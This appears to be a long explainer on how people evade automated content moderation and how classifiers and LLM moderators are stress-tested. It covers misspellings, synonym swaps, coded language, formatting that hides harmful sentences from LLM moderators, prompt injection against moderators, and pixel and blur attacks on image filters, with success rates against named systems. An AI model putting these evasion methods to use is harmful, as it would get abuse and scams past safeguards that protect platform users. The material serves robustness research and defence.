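# How machine-learning content moderation is evaded, and how its robustness is tested before deployment

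## How does automated moderation work, and what counts as evading it?

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what its users may post. The largest platforms receive billions of posts, far more than people could read, so software makes most of the first decisions. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, divides this software into two kinds. Hash-matching recognises copies of material that a platform has already banned, and predictive machine learning estimates whether new material breaks a rule. Evasion is when a user alters a post, for example by respelling a word or cropping a picture, so that the software allows it but other people still understand it.

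The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traced the history of these tools in July 2026. Platforms began with spam filters and keyword blacklists, and used hash-matching against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, described a "fairly recent" use of AI to find and remove violent extremist posts. When the human moderation workforce shrank suddenly early in the pandemic in 2020, platforms relied on software instead, and they kept using it afterward.

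Much automated moderation uses a moderation classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. A newer tool is the LLM moderator, a large language model that a platform instructs or trains to judge content against a written policy. Meta had recently started testing enforcement tools built on such models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

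### One post, from upload to appeal

The fullest public account of the process comes from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. For *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), its staff spent two years talking with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble, and drew up a simplified sequence that may not match any one service exactly. An invented post can illustrate the sequence, such as a photograph of a famous investor with a caption promising to double the reader's money.

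When the user uploads the post, software first compares it with databases of known rule-breaking material, and a match stops publication. The software compares hashes, which The Markup's *How automated content moderation works even when it doesn't work* (2024) describes as short combinations of letters and numbers that can each represent an entire post. An ordinary hash changes completely if one character or pixel changes. For images, platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, which changes little when the image changes little, and they treat two hashes that differ only slightly as a match. Meta calls its databases Media Matching Service banks, and the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* discusses them among the company's automated removal systems.

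Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) uses three pictures to illustrate the problem of deciding how closely a post must match known misinformation before software removes it. The first is a misleading health headline. The second is a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost the same, but two small word changes make the headline true. People can easily tell which are misleading. Software that matches loosely will remove the true headline along with the false one, while software that matches strictly will let the screenshot through.

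Suppose the investor photograph is new, so nothing matches. The post goes live, typically within seconds, and a classifier scores it (on some services the scoring comes before publication). At Meta, one model predicts whether the content breaks a rule, and a separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a person. The system acts when the score is above a decision threshold, and there is often more than one threshold. If this platform deletes posts at 0.95 and sends them to reviewers at 0.60, a scam that scores 0.83 goes to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes such an arrangement without giving numbers, with automatic removal only where a violation is extremely likely. Platforms set their thresholds by deciding which errors they can better tolerate. An LLM moderator may return a verdict with no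 score, in which case the wording of its policy partly determines how readily the system acts.

The scam now waits in a queue, because flagged posts outnumber the available reviewers. Ofcom found that services commonly rank the queue by likely harm or likely audience. Services also choose whether the post stays visible while it waits. Leaving it up protects people whose posts the classifier flagged by mistake, but gives the scammer more time. Reviewers specialise by language and subject, and can pass hard cases up to policy staff, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

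The "reviewer" may now be a large language model instead of a person. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in June 2026 that Meta had moved about half of its human review requests to large language models that year, and that human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%. These figures come from a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which adds that people usually still handle appeals.

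If the scam had scored 0.40, it would have entered the review queue only if a user reported it. The last stage is the appeal. The poster can contest a removal and, on some services, a person who reported a post can contest the decision to leave it up. Some decisions cannot be appealed. For example, The Markup found that Instagram had demoted images of the Israel–Hamas war and denied users the option to appeal.

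Human moderators therefore review only posts that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. A post that the classifier scores low can stay up indefinitely if its readers don't want to report it.

### The basic measurements

A classifier's results on a set of posts can be summarized in four counts: rule-breaking posts it flagged, rule-breaking posts it passed, permitted posts it flagged, and permitted posts it passed. To measure evasion, testers alter the rule-breaking posts and run the classifier on them again. The numbers below are invented.

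| Posts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Rule-breaking, as first written | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| The same 200, after alteration | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches:

recall = rule-breaking posts flagged ÷ all rule-breaking posts = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

Precision is the share of flagged content that really breaks the rules:

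precision = rule-breaking posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged = 160 ÷ (160 + 98) = 62%

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted content that the system wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = permitted posts flagged ÷ all permitted posts = 98 ÷ 9,800 = 1%

More than a third of the flagged posts in this set are permitted, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because permitted posts far outnumber rule-breaking ones. Prevalence, the share of content that breaks the rules, is 2% here. If it were 0.2%, the same classifier would catch 16 of 20 rule-breaking posts and wrongly flag about 100 permitted ones, so precision would drop to 14%.

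The bottom row of the table gives robust recall, which is recall on rule-breaking content after someone has altered it to evade detection: 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. It also gives the attack success rate, the share of attacked items that pass:

attack success rate = altered posts passed ÷ all posts attacked = 140 ÷ 200 = 70%

The two rates add up to 100% here, but they don't always. Forty of the 200 posts passed moderation before they were altered, and many researchers exclude such posts because they didn't need the attack to get through. If those 40 still pass after alteration, the attack got 100 of the remaining 160 posts through, for an attack success rate of 62.5%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless its denominator is also given.

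The same goes for the figures that platforms publish. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that, for most categories, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaida content that Facebook removed before any person saw it. These percentages are shares of the content that the company acted on, so they leave out posts that nobody found and don't measure recall. In the table's example, if users report one in twenty of the posts that the classifier misses and reviewers remove every rule-breaking post they receive, the classifier accounts for 160 of 162 removals, or 99%, before alteration. After alteration it still accounts for 60 of 67, or 90%, although recall has fallen from 80% to 30%.

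Meta's more recent claims have a similar gap. The company stated in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes that statement alongside Meta employees, who told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Both could be true, since the average over all posts can improve while results in some languages get worse. The quoted statement gives no denominators and no results for posts that users had altered to evade the system.

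### A definition of evasion

Let x be a post that breaks a rule, and x′ the altered version that the user actually submits. Write s(x′) for the classifier's score and t for the lowest threshold at which the system does anything, including sending the post to a reviewer. Write h(x′) = 1 if a human reader still gets the harmful meaning of x, and h(x′) = 0 otherwise. The altered post evades moderation when

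s(x′) < t and h(x′) = 1.

For an LLM moderator that gives no score, a verdict of "safe" replaces the first condition. The attacker in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) has the same two goals: to get a benign decision from the moderation system and to keep the content recognisably harmful to human readers.

Each condition excludes some posts. A scrambled post that the classifier passes but nobody can read is not an evasion, because its author has in effect censored it. If readers could not understand 30 of the 140 altered posts that passed in the table, only 110 would count as evasions, and the attack success rate would fall from 70% to 55% of the 200. A post sent to the review queue has not yet evaded moderation. An unaltered post that the classifier misses is an ordinary false negative, which does the same harm as an evasion but needs a different remedy.

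The second condition is harder to measure. A computer can check s(x′) < t thousands of times an hour, but people have to judge h(x′), and their judgments differ. A dealer's customers may understand a code word that nobody else does, including the person who labels the test data. It is probably best to use the judgment of the readers the poster wants to reach, but testers seldom have access to them.

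A post can also evade an LLM moderator by including text meant to steer its verdict. This is possible because the moderator reads the post alongside its own instructions. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, and it counts as evasion if the moderator labels the post "safe" but people still see the harm.

### How this differs from the classic adversarial example

Research on fooling machine-learning models developed around a narrower problem. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. They called these altered images adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST keeps a reference taxonomy of the field. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still defines evasion attacks largely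 in these terms, as modified samples that stay close to the original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences shared one set of rules, and asked who would actually attack a system that way. The attacker receives a random item x from the data, with true label y, and adds whichever change δ, of size at most ε, most increases the model's error. The defender's result is the share of items for which the model's answer f(x + δ) differs from y.

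Those rules fit moderation badly. They measure the size of a change by summing over pixels, which tracks human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible to people, but for most images it is a large change by the usual measures. A model could resist every change smaller than ε and still fail on a cropped copy. The average also includes permitted items, so an attack that pushes a holiday photograph into "unsafe" counts as a success for the attacker. Robust recall excludes such cases, which no one trying to get banned material past a filter wants.

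More importantly, the attacker has no reason to hide the alteration. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but its viewers are complicit and will tolerate odd cropping or a big border as long as they can follow the fight. The researchers looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an invisible change, and found no compelling case. Subtlety can help an attack last longer or make it easier to deny, but an attacker who cannot manage it will use a more obvious change.

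They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, and two of their categories cover most of moderation. In a *content-preserving* attack, the poster starts with a particular item, such as an intimate picture of a particular person, and can change it in any way that leaves that person recognisable. In a *content-constrained* attack, there is no starting item, so there is no original to measure changes against. A spammer, for example, needs to get some advertisement through and can create one from scratch with the filter in mind.

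The NIST taxonomy contains some support for this view. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Out of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the study's researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. The study covers only one product and a small number of adversarial samples. It also leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have marked those as confidently safe. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how common evasion was, but the study does show that some real attackers used these simple methods.

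### What attackers know

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Getting white-box access to a platform's own classifier would normally take a leak or an insider, and the main reason to test against white-box attacks is to learn the worst case. Attackers can partly make up for lacking this access by building a substitute model, developing attacks with full knowledge of it, and trying them on the real target, where they often work too.

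Some moderation services return a confidence score, so an attacker who sees the score fall from 0.97 to 0.90 learns that a change helped even though the post is still blocked. Others return only the decision. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, a number they call relatively small.

A person posting on a live platform has less information than either case suggests. They can see whether the post stays up or comes down, perhaps hours later, but not whether the cause was a classifier, a hash match, a reviewer or a user report. They may not be able to tell that a post has been demoted at all. Platforms can also suspend people who keep breaking the rules, so the query budget, meaning the number of tries an attacker gets, depends on the number of accounts. Ten accounts that each survive three removals allow about thirty tries.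 Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary accounts and no inside knowledge, which seems to describe most people who try to evade moderation. An organised group with a stock of accounts can make more tries, even if it knows no more about the model.

### Who they are

Spammers care about volume rather than any one message, so they can drop whatever the filter catches and keep whatever passes. Scammers are more constrained because the victim has to believe the post, and visible tampering may put the victim off. A moderator can still find other clues. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a system that used unusually low prices and a suspicious web address to catch a fake shop displaying a sporting-goods chain's real logo.

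Harassers usually need to preserve something specific, such as a name, a face, or a threat that the target will understand. The target doesn't want the post and may well report it, so evading the classifier may keep it up for only a few hours, though that can be enough. Extremist propagandists are closer to the boxing pirate. Their followers want the material, will tolerate a lot of distortion, and are unlikely to report it, so moderators can't rely on user reports to catch what the classifier misses.

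Some people respell words even though they have broken no rule, because they expect the software to misjudge their posts. EFF lists several findings of wrongful removal, including human-rights documentation lost to automated enforcement against extremism and legitimate LGBTQ posts that moderation systems suppressed. Someone who has lost a post this way and has no working appeal has good reason to respell the risky word next time. This is not evasion under the definition above, since the content was permitted all along. But harassers and people describing harassment use the same respellings, and a classifier trained to treat the respelling itself as a warning sign will flag both.

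## How does harmful text get past a classifier?

A classifier works on numbers, so software first splits a post into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The classifier has learned from labelled examples how strongly each token suggests that a post breaks a rule, and it combines these signals into a score.

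An invented classifier shows how fragile this can be. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights to a starting value to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the starting value is −1.8, which is low because most posts are harmless, and the word "clown" has a weight of 3.5. The other words in "you are a clown" have weights of zero, so z is 1.7 and the score is 0.85. If the user types "clowwn" instead, the software doesn't find it in the vocabulary and substitutes a token that stands for any unknown word. If that token's weight is also zero, z stays at −1.8 and the score is 0.14. A platform that sends posts to reviewers at 0.60 would catch the first version but miss the second, although readers barely see the difference.

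The user could also keep the insult and surround it with pleasant words. If those words have a combined weight of −1.5, the score falls to 0.55, which is again below the threshold.

Language models handle unfamiliar words less crudely. They split such a word into tokens that are in their vocabulary, so "clowwn" might become "clow" and "wn", and they interpret each token using the text around it. The words "You are a", for example, suggest that an insult may follow. Still, the tokens carry less information than the whole word did, and how well the model interprets them depends on its training data.

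### Character changes

The simplest evasions alter characters, for example by doubling a letter, inserting a full stop or removing a space. Readers still understand the text fully and without effort, but it no longer contains the token that the classifier learned to associate with abuse.

Much of the early evidence concerns Perspective, a service from Google and its Jigsaw unit that scores how "toxic" a comment is. In February 2017, shortly after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine sample phrases from the service's demonstration site, as reported in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. The phrases originally scored between 79% and 91%. After small changes to the insulting words, all nine scored 20% or less, and one scored 2%.

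Nine phrases are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers describe an attack that involves trying changes until one works. Random misspellings had much less effect, and Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" to them. But a change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word elsewhere, so an attacker could build a dictionary of working misspellings. Perspective also made the opposite mistake when the researchers negated the phrases to say that people were *not* stupid, and the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both errors suggest that the score depended more on particular words than on the sentence's meaning.

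Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers, five that worked on whole words and two that worked on short runs of characters, and tried six automatic text changes on each. They measured F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Deleting all the spaces turned each comment into a single unknown word, and the word-based classifiers' F1 on hate speech fell from between 0.43 and 0.76 to 0.01 or less. The character-based classifiers' F1 fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55, because most of the letter sequences they relied on were still there. Misspellings also leave some of these sequences intact, as "clowwn" still contains "clo" and "low".

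For one of the word-based models, the unknown-word token had become a sign of harmless text. Respelling an insult would then both remove evidence of abuse and add evidence that the text is harmless.

The character-based classifiers were weaker against added words. When the researchers appended common harmless words to hateful comments, F1 dropped to about 0.5. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding abuse to a friendly comment makes it abusive, but an abusive comment stays abusive when friendly words are added. A classifier that simply weighs all the evidence in a text treats the two cases alike.

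They also retested Perspective, which Google had evidently updated. Eight of the nine altered phrases from 2017 now scored between 0.53 and 0.94. They then removed the spaces from each phrase and added one friendly word, and all nine scored below 0.40, the range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service has not significantly improved since 2017, though it concentrates on negated insults rather than misspellings. The two findings are compatible if Google dealt with the known misspellings but the scores still depended heavily on individual words.

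Character changes are also the easiest kind to undo. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested the 2018 spacing and added-word changes on five newer systems. The three that already split run-together text into words before scoring it lost at most 14 percentage points of recall. Removing the spaces cut recall from 66% to zero in a system without that step. Look-alike symbols from other alphabets lowered recall by an average of 37 points across the five systems, but by only 7 once the researchers added a routine that replaced them with ordinary letters.

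Language models seem to resist misspellings even better. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen moderation systems with an older method that misspells words automatically. The share of harmful texts that passed ranged from 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62% for the small version of ShieldGemma, Google's open moderation model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 9%. These figures overstate the effect of misspelling because they include texts that the system would have missed anyway. The larger ShieldGemma, for example, passed 38% of the misspelled texts, but in a separate test it missed between 25% and 55% of unaltered texts, depending on the type of harm.

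### Word substitution

Spelling correction doesn't help when every word is already spelled correctly. If an attacker replaces "clown" with "buffoon", the new word may have appeared too rarely in abusive training posts for the classifier to give it much weight. Readers still recognize the insult as long as the new word is about as strong as the old one.

Software struggles to reword offensive text so that it gets past a classifier but still offends. Rusert and colleagues note that an ordinary synonym for an offensive word is often milder, so replacing the word removes the offence as well as avoiding detection. They looked for better replacements in the language of people who had already got past the classifiers. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged, which left 8.5 million. Many of these had presumably been removed because users or moderators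 objected, though some people may have deleted their own tweets for unrelated reasons.

The researchers used this collection to adjust a general word embedding of Twitter language. A word embedding is a map that places words close together if people use them in similar ways. The first replacement that Perspective would miss was on average the 11th-nearest word to an offensive one before the adjustment and the 3rd-nearest after it. Some of the new neighbours were respellings that users had invented, so this method partly overlaps with character changes.

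In one study, a simulated attacker could not see the target system at all. It used a different classifier as a stand-in to find which words mattered most, replaced them, and submitted the result to the target. Before the attack, five systems caught between 54% and 69% of the 240 offensive tweets in a test set. Across the versions of the attack, that share fell by 11 to 46 percentage points. On a second, larger set, the systems caught 82% to 99% before the attack and lost at least 33 points. Perspective, one of the five, fell from 97% to between 47% and 58% on that set, depending on the stand-in.

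Two of the five systems were built on the same language model, BERT, but one was the most robust of the leading systems and the other was the least. The researchers suspect that the difference came from how the text was prepared. The less robust system removed common words such as "the" before scoring, so it had less context and its score depended more on the words an attacker would change.

Not all of the altered tweets kept their full meaning. Crowdworkers judged a sample of 50, and by majority vote 31 kept the same meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. If an evasion has to keep the full meaning, more than a third of the sample doesn't qualify. The altered tweets were almost as readable as the originals, with 70% easy to read compared with 74%.

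Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, gave the attacker more information. Their method, ToxicTrap, masks the words of a toxic comment one at a time to measure how much each one affects the score. It then alters the most influential words, using both synonyms and small character changes, until the model classifies the comment as benign. Automatic checks limit how much the altered sentence can differ from the original.

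One target was a multilabel model, which can mark the same comment as an insult, a threat and an obscenity, so the attack had to avoid every label at once. It did so for more than 98% of the toxic comments that the model had caught before alteration, averaging about 50 queries each. Against a model trained on tweets, the corresponding success rate was about 72%. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the attack could use the models' exact scores with no risk of account suspension.

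A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows how much these figures depend on automatic checks of meaning. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gathered about 940,000 altered texts from 25 attack methods, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, and had people judge a random sample of 200. The judges found 88.5% still toxic, and 79.6% natural enough for a person to have written. In one failed example, the software had turned a complaint about "incompetent" people running a city into praise for "capable" ones. If the same 88.5% held for the multilabel attack, its success rate would fall from over 98% to a still high 87% or so. But because the sample mixes texts from different attacks, it can't show whether the comments that lost their toxicity were the ones that fooled the model most easily.

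Zhu and colleagues filtered out most of the bad examples and submitted the remaining 38,539 texts to four systems that the attacks had not been developed against. Llama Guard, an open LLM moderator from Meta, passed 77% of them. Detoxify, an open classifier, passed 36%, and OpenAI's moderation service passed 22%. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-3.5 as its moderator in this test, passed only 9%. But it also flagged 60% of a smaller set of permitted comments that the researchers had altered to look toxic, while Llama Guard flagged 3%. NeMo Guardrails may therefore have missed fewer harmful texts partly because it flags more text in general.

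### Rephrasing and coded meaning

A user can also rewrite the whole sentence to avoid insulting words. Readers understand that "Every circus needs someone like you" means "you are a clown", but the classifier doesn't make that inference. Cleaning up the text doesn't help, because every word is already familiar and correctly spelled.

The BODEGA benchmark allows a comparison between rewriting and smaller changes. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built it to test classifiers that look for misinformation. It covers four tasks, which are to detect strongly partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The researchers ran eight attack methods against four models of increasing size. They scored each attempt as

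BODEGA score = decision changed (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

and averaged the scores. The two similarities run from 0 to 1, and software estimates both of them. The table shows how one method of each kind did across the four tasks, averaged over the models.

| What the attack changes | Decisions changed | Similarity of meaning, when the decision changed | Queries per text |
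|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 19–33% | 0.70–0.83 | 27–391 |
| Words (the strongest such method on most tasks) | 62–90% | 0.42–0.72 | 76–910 |
| Whole sentences | 41–82% | 0.09–0.38 | about 12 |

The "decisions changed" column also counts credible texts that an attack made look false, so the percentages are not attack success rates for misinformation alone.

Rewriting whole sentences changed many decisions with very few queries but, judging by the software measure, usually ruined the meaning. The paraphrasing program in the test dates from 2018, well before current language models. The scoring also works against this kind of attack, because it depends partly on how many characters the two texts share in sequence. "Every circus needs someone like you" shares few with "you are a clown", so its BODEGA score would be low even if it kept the insult intact. *Attacking Misinformation Detection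 Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) applies the same benchmark to newer rewriting methods and keeps the character measure, but also treats the three parts of the score separately.

Automatic scores can also err in the other direction. In an example that Przybyła and colleagues call good-quality, an attack changed the first word of a sentence from "Despite" to "Given", and a propaganda detector that had been 95% certain of its verdict reversed it. Neither word is propaganda, so the detector was relying on something incidental. But the change also reverses the logical link between the two halves of the sentence, and a careful reader might not accept that the meaning is the same.

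The larger models in the benchmark were generally more accurate but not harder to fool. On the claim-checking task, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B, a Google language model with seven billion parameters, than against the much smaller BERT. BERT was the more robust of the two on three of the four tasks, and the researchers don't know why. Given these results, a platform can't assume that a more accurate classifier is also more robust.

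Coded language hides meaning more thoroughly than rephrasing does. If the members of a forum agree to call a disliked neighbour "the gardener", then "someone should talk to the gardener" may be a call to harass that person, though outsiders would think it was about gardening. The harmful meaning depends on the group's shared history, so a moderator that sees only that post has almost no evidence of it. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists on Weibo, a Chinese social network, avoided keyword filters by replacing censored words with others that sound the same. The activists were escaping state censorship rather than spreading abuse, but the filter fails for the same reason in both cases.

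Measured results for this class are scarce. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a benchmark of toxic language that is hard to detect because of its meaning. They report "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective across several of the benchmark's categories. Because the benchmark was built from hard cases, its results don't show how common such posts are.

Codes are of limited use because outsiders don't understand them. A scammer can't use one on strangers, and a harasser can only use one that the target knows. If a code spreads to a wide audience, moderators can learn it too and add it to the policy or the training data.

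### Visual layout

The fourth class leaves the harmful words intact and changes how they look. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, the main study of this class, Yang and colleagues mixed harmful sentences of up to ten words into harmless text, such as glowing hotel and restaurant reviews. They used spacing, position and visual emphasis to make the harmful words stand out.

The attack relies on a difference between what the reader sees and what the model receives. On the page, emphasis draws the reader's eye to certain words, which the reader can join into a sentence even with other words in between. The model receives one long sequence of tokens, in which the harmful words are far apart and surrounded by praise for a hotel. Colour or bold type may be missing altogether. The 2018 attacks that added friendly words had a similar effect on the score, but in this attack the reader can also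 see from the formatting which words to ignore.

#### The user studies

The researchers began with 108 combinations of ways to divide, place and emphasise the harmful text. To find out which ones people could read, they ran two online studies with 370 participants in all. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of passages that hid the same kind of content in different ways, and chose the passage where it was easier to recognise. This narrowed the combinations to 21.

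In the second study, 250 people read 21 passages each on their phones, one for each remaining combination. They said whether they saw anything harmful and typed out the words they had found. The typed answers showed that some people who claimed to have recognised the message had only copied words from the surrounding text. After the researchers checked the answers by hand, recognition ranged from 72% to 92% across combinations, with an average of 80%. They kept the ten combinations that reached at least 80%.

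Participants knew they were looking for harmful language. To check whether the warning alone made people report harm, the researchers gave two further groups passages with nothing harmful in them. These groups reported harm in only about 3% of their judgments, so the participants weren't reporting harm just because they had been warned. But the warning probably made them read more closely. Someone scrolling past a hotel review would have less reason to look for a second message, and Yang and colleagues accept that their figures describe attentive, informed readers.

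#### The moderation systems

The thirteen systems were a mix of dedicated moderation services and general language models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and a smaller company, Enkrypt AI. The researchers published single-attempt results for ten of them, using the combination that people had recognised most often (92% of the time). The table shows results for six of the ten, with the range across five categories of harm.

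| System | Unaltered texts caught | Altered texts caught, one try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Perspective (Google) | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 45–75% | 0% |

The study's main result is for attackers who could submit up to three versions of a text and needed only one to pass. Human recognition was above 86% and detection by the systems was below 1%, so nearly every text that readers recognised had also passed.

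In an additional test, four older models based on BERT and its relatives resisted this attack slightly better than the systems in the main test, catching between 12% and 16% of the altered texts after three tries. They were worse at moderation overall, though, having caught only 60% to 69% of the texts before alteration. As with the misspellings, the evasion rates include texts that the systems would have missed anyway, which inflates the rate a lot for ShieldGemma and very little for GPT-4o. All of the language models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer ones would do.

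The attack also worked on longer messages. More than 90% of altered harmful sentences of up to twenty words got past Perspective and Azure. Changing the decision threshold made little difference, because any setting strict enough to help made the systems much less accurate on an even mix of harmful and harmless text.

Scattering harmful words through harmless text, with no visual emphasis, evaded Perspective about 70% of the time, and the best formatting raised this to 99%. Yang and colleagues credit the visual cues, but formatting that never reaches a model can't change its score. The extra evasion must come from something that did reach it, perhaps formatting codes in the text or a different arrangement of the words. Part of the measured effect may therefore depend on how the researchers fed formatted text to the systems, which a platform might do differently.

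### Does the layout attack fit real platforms?

Yang and colleagues submitted their texts directly to the moderation systems rather than posting them on a live platform. They surveyed the formatting options on Reddit, X, Discord, Stack Overflow and YouTube, and used only styles that ordinary users could produce on at least some of them. When the researchers excluded highlighting, as they considered necessary for Reddit, evasion still reached up to 100% with three tries, and recognition was at least 84%.

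The effect depends on where a platform removes formatting. Some services may show readers bold or coloured text but send only the plain words to the classifier, and these would be the most exposed. If a service strips the formatting before anyone sees the post, readers lose the cues too. They see a review with strange words scattered through it, which may pass moderation without conveying anything, so it would not count as evasion.

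In an appendix on this second case, the researchers report that a version made only of ordinary characters kept about 80% recognition, so stripping the formatting would not necessarily protect a platform. They give no detection rate for that version, so it is unclear whether it would also get past the thirteen systems. This is the most important question for platforms that allow only plain text.

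Apps usually rewrap text to fit the display, so words that line up on one phone may not line up on another. This should disrupt arrangements that depend on exact position more than those that depend on emphasis. Posts also have length limits, which the survey lists as 280 characters for X. A ten-word message would take up perhaps a fifth of that, leaving room for only a sentence or two of harmless text around it.

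The formatting also stands out to people who were not meant to see the message. Any of them can report the post, and a reviewer who sees it as it appears on the site should be able to read it, although one who sees only the extracted text might not. Scammers have little use for the method because their posts need to look genuine.

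## How do harmful images get past classifiers and image matching?

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. Its early steps respond to edges and patches of colour, and later steps combine these into shapes, objects and finally a score. People can recognise a scene even when nearly every number has changed, as in a black-and-white copy. A classifier has only learned which patterns of numbers went with the label "unsafe" in its training images, so an edit can remove the patterns it relies on while leaving the scene easy for a person to recognise.

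### Pixel changes calculated from the model

The most precise way to remove those patterns is to calculate the change from the model itself. An attacker who has the model's parameters can work out, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would push the model towards a wrong answer. This set of directions is called the gradient. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, write the attacker's problem as

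maximise L(θ, x + Δx, y) over Δx, subject to ‖Δx‖ < ε

Here x is the image, Δx is the change, y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The bound ε keeps the change small, in this case by limiting how much any pixel value can change.

Tiny changes to an image can be enough to evade a classifier, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1 (224 × 224 pixels, with three values each). The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.002 or −0.002 and adds the results to get z, which is 2 for this image. The formula from the text classifier above turns z into a score of 0.88. The attacker then moves every value by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers z by only 0.00002, but together they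 lower it by 3.0, and the score drops to 0.27. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the moves would have cancelled out, and z would typically have changed by about 0.008.

Real networks are not simple sums, so attackers usually recalculate the gradient after each small step, but gradient attacks still do far more damage than random noise. Qu and colleagues tested five conventional image classifiers and two open vision-language models (language models that also accept images), using the same cap of 0.01. They attacked each model on samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly. Random noise left at least 94% of the decisions correct, while the most damaging gradient attack on the conventional classifiers left 0.3% or less. LLaVA, the more robust of the two vision-language models, kept between 46% and 78% of its correct decisions on real-world images, depending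 on the attack method. The samples included safe images that the attack pushed towards "unsafe", so these figures do not measure robust recall.

The researchers could not run these attacks on GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, because they had no access to its gradients. An attacker has the same problem with a platform's own classifier, and may have to calculate the change on a substitute model. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which such changes worked much less often on the real target under realistic conditions, where the two models differed in the source of their training images, their design, or the number of examples of each class. An attacker usually knows none of these details about an unfamiliar service.

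In the example of the invented classifier, suppose the target's weights have the same sign as the substitute's for only 60% of the pixel values. The changes to the other 40% then push z the wrong way, which leaves a fifth of the original effect, so the score drops only from 0.88 to 0.80.

### Ordinary edits against commercial services

Alecci and colleagues tested a cruder approach that needs no model. They applied seven ordinary edits to images and submitted the results to three commercial moderation services, making about 600,000 queries. The services were Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation, a free service that OpenAI says is built on GPT-4o. Four of the edits, two types of blur and two types of noise, vary in strength. The other three are fixed edits that convert the image to greyscale, invert its colours like a photographic negative, or swap its red,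 green and blue channels.

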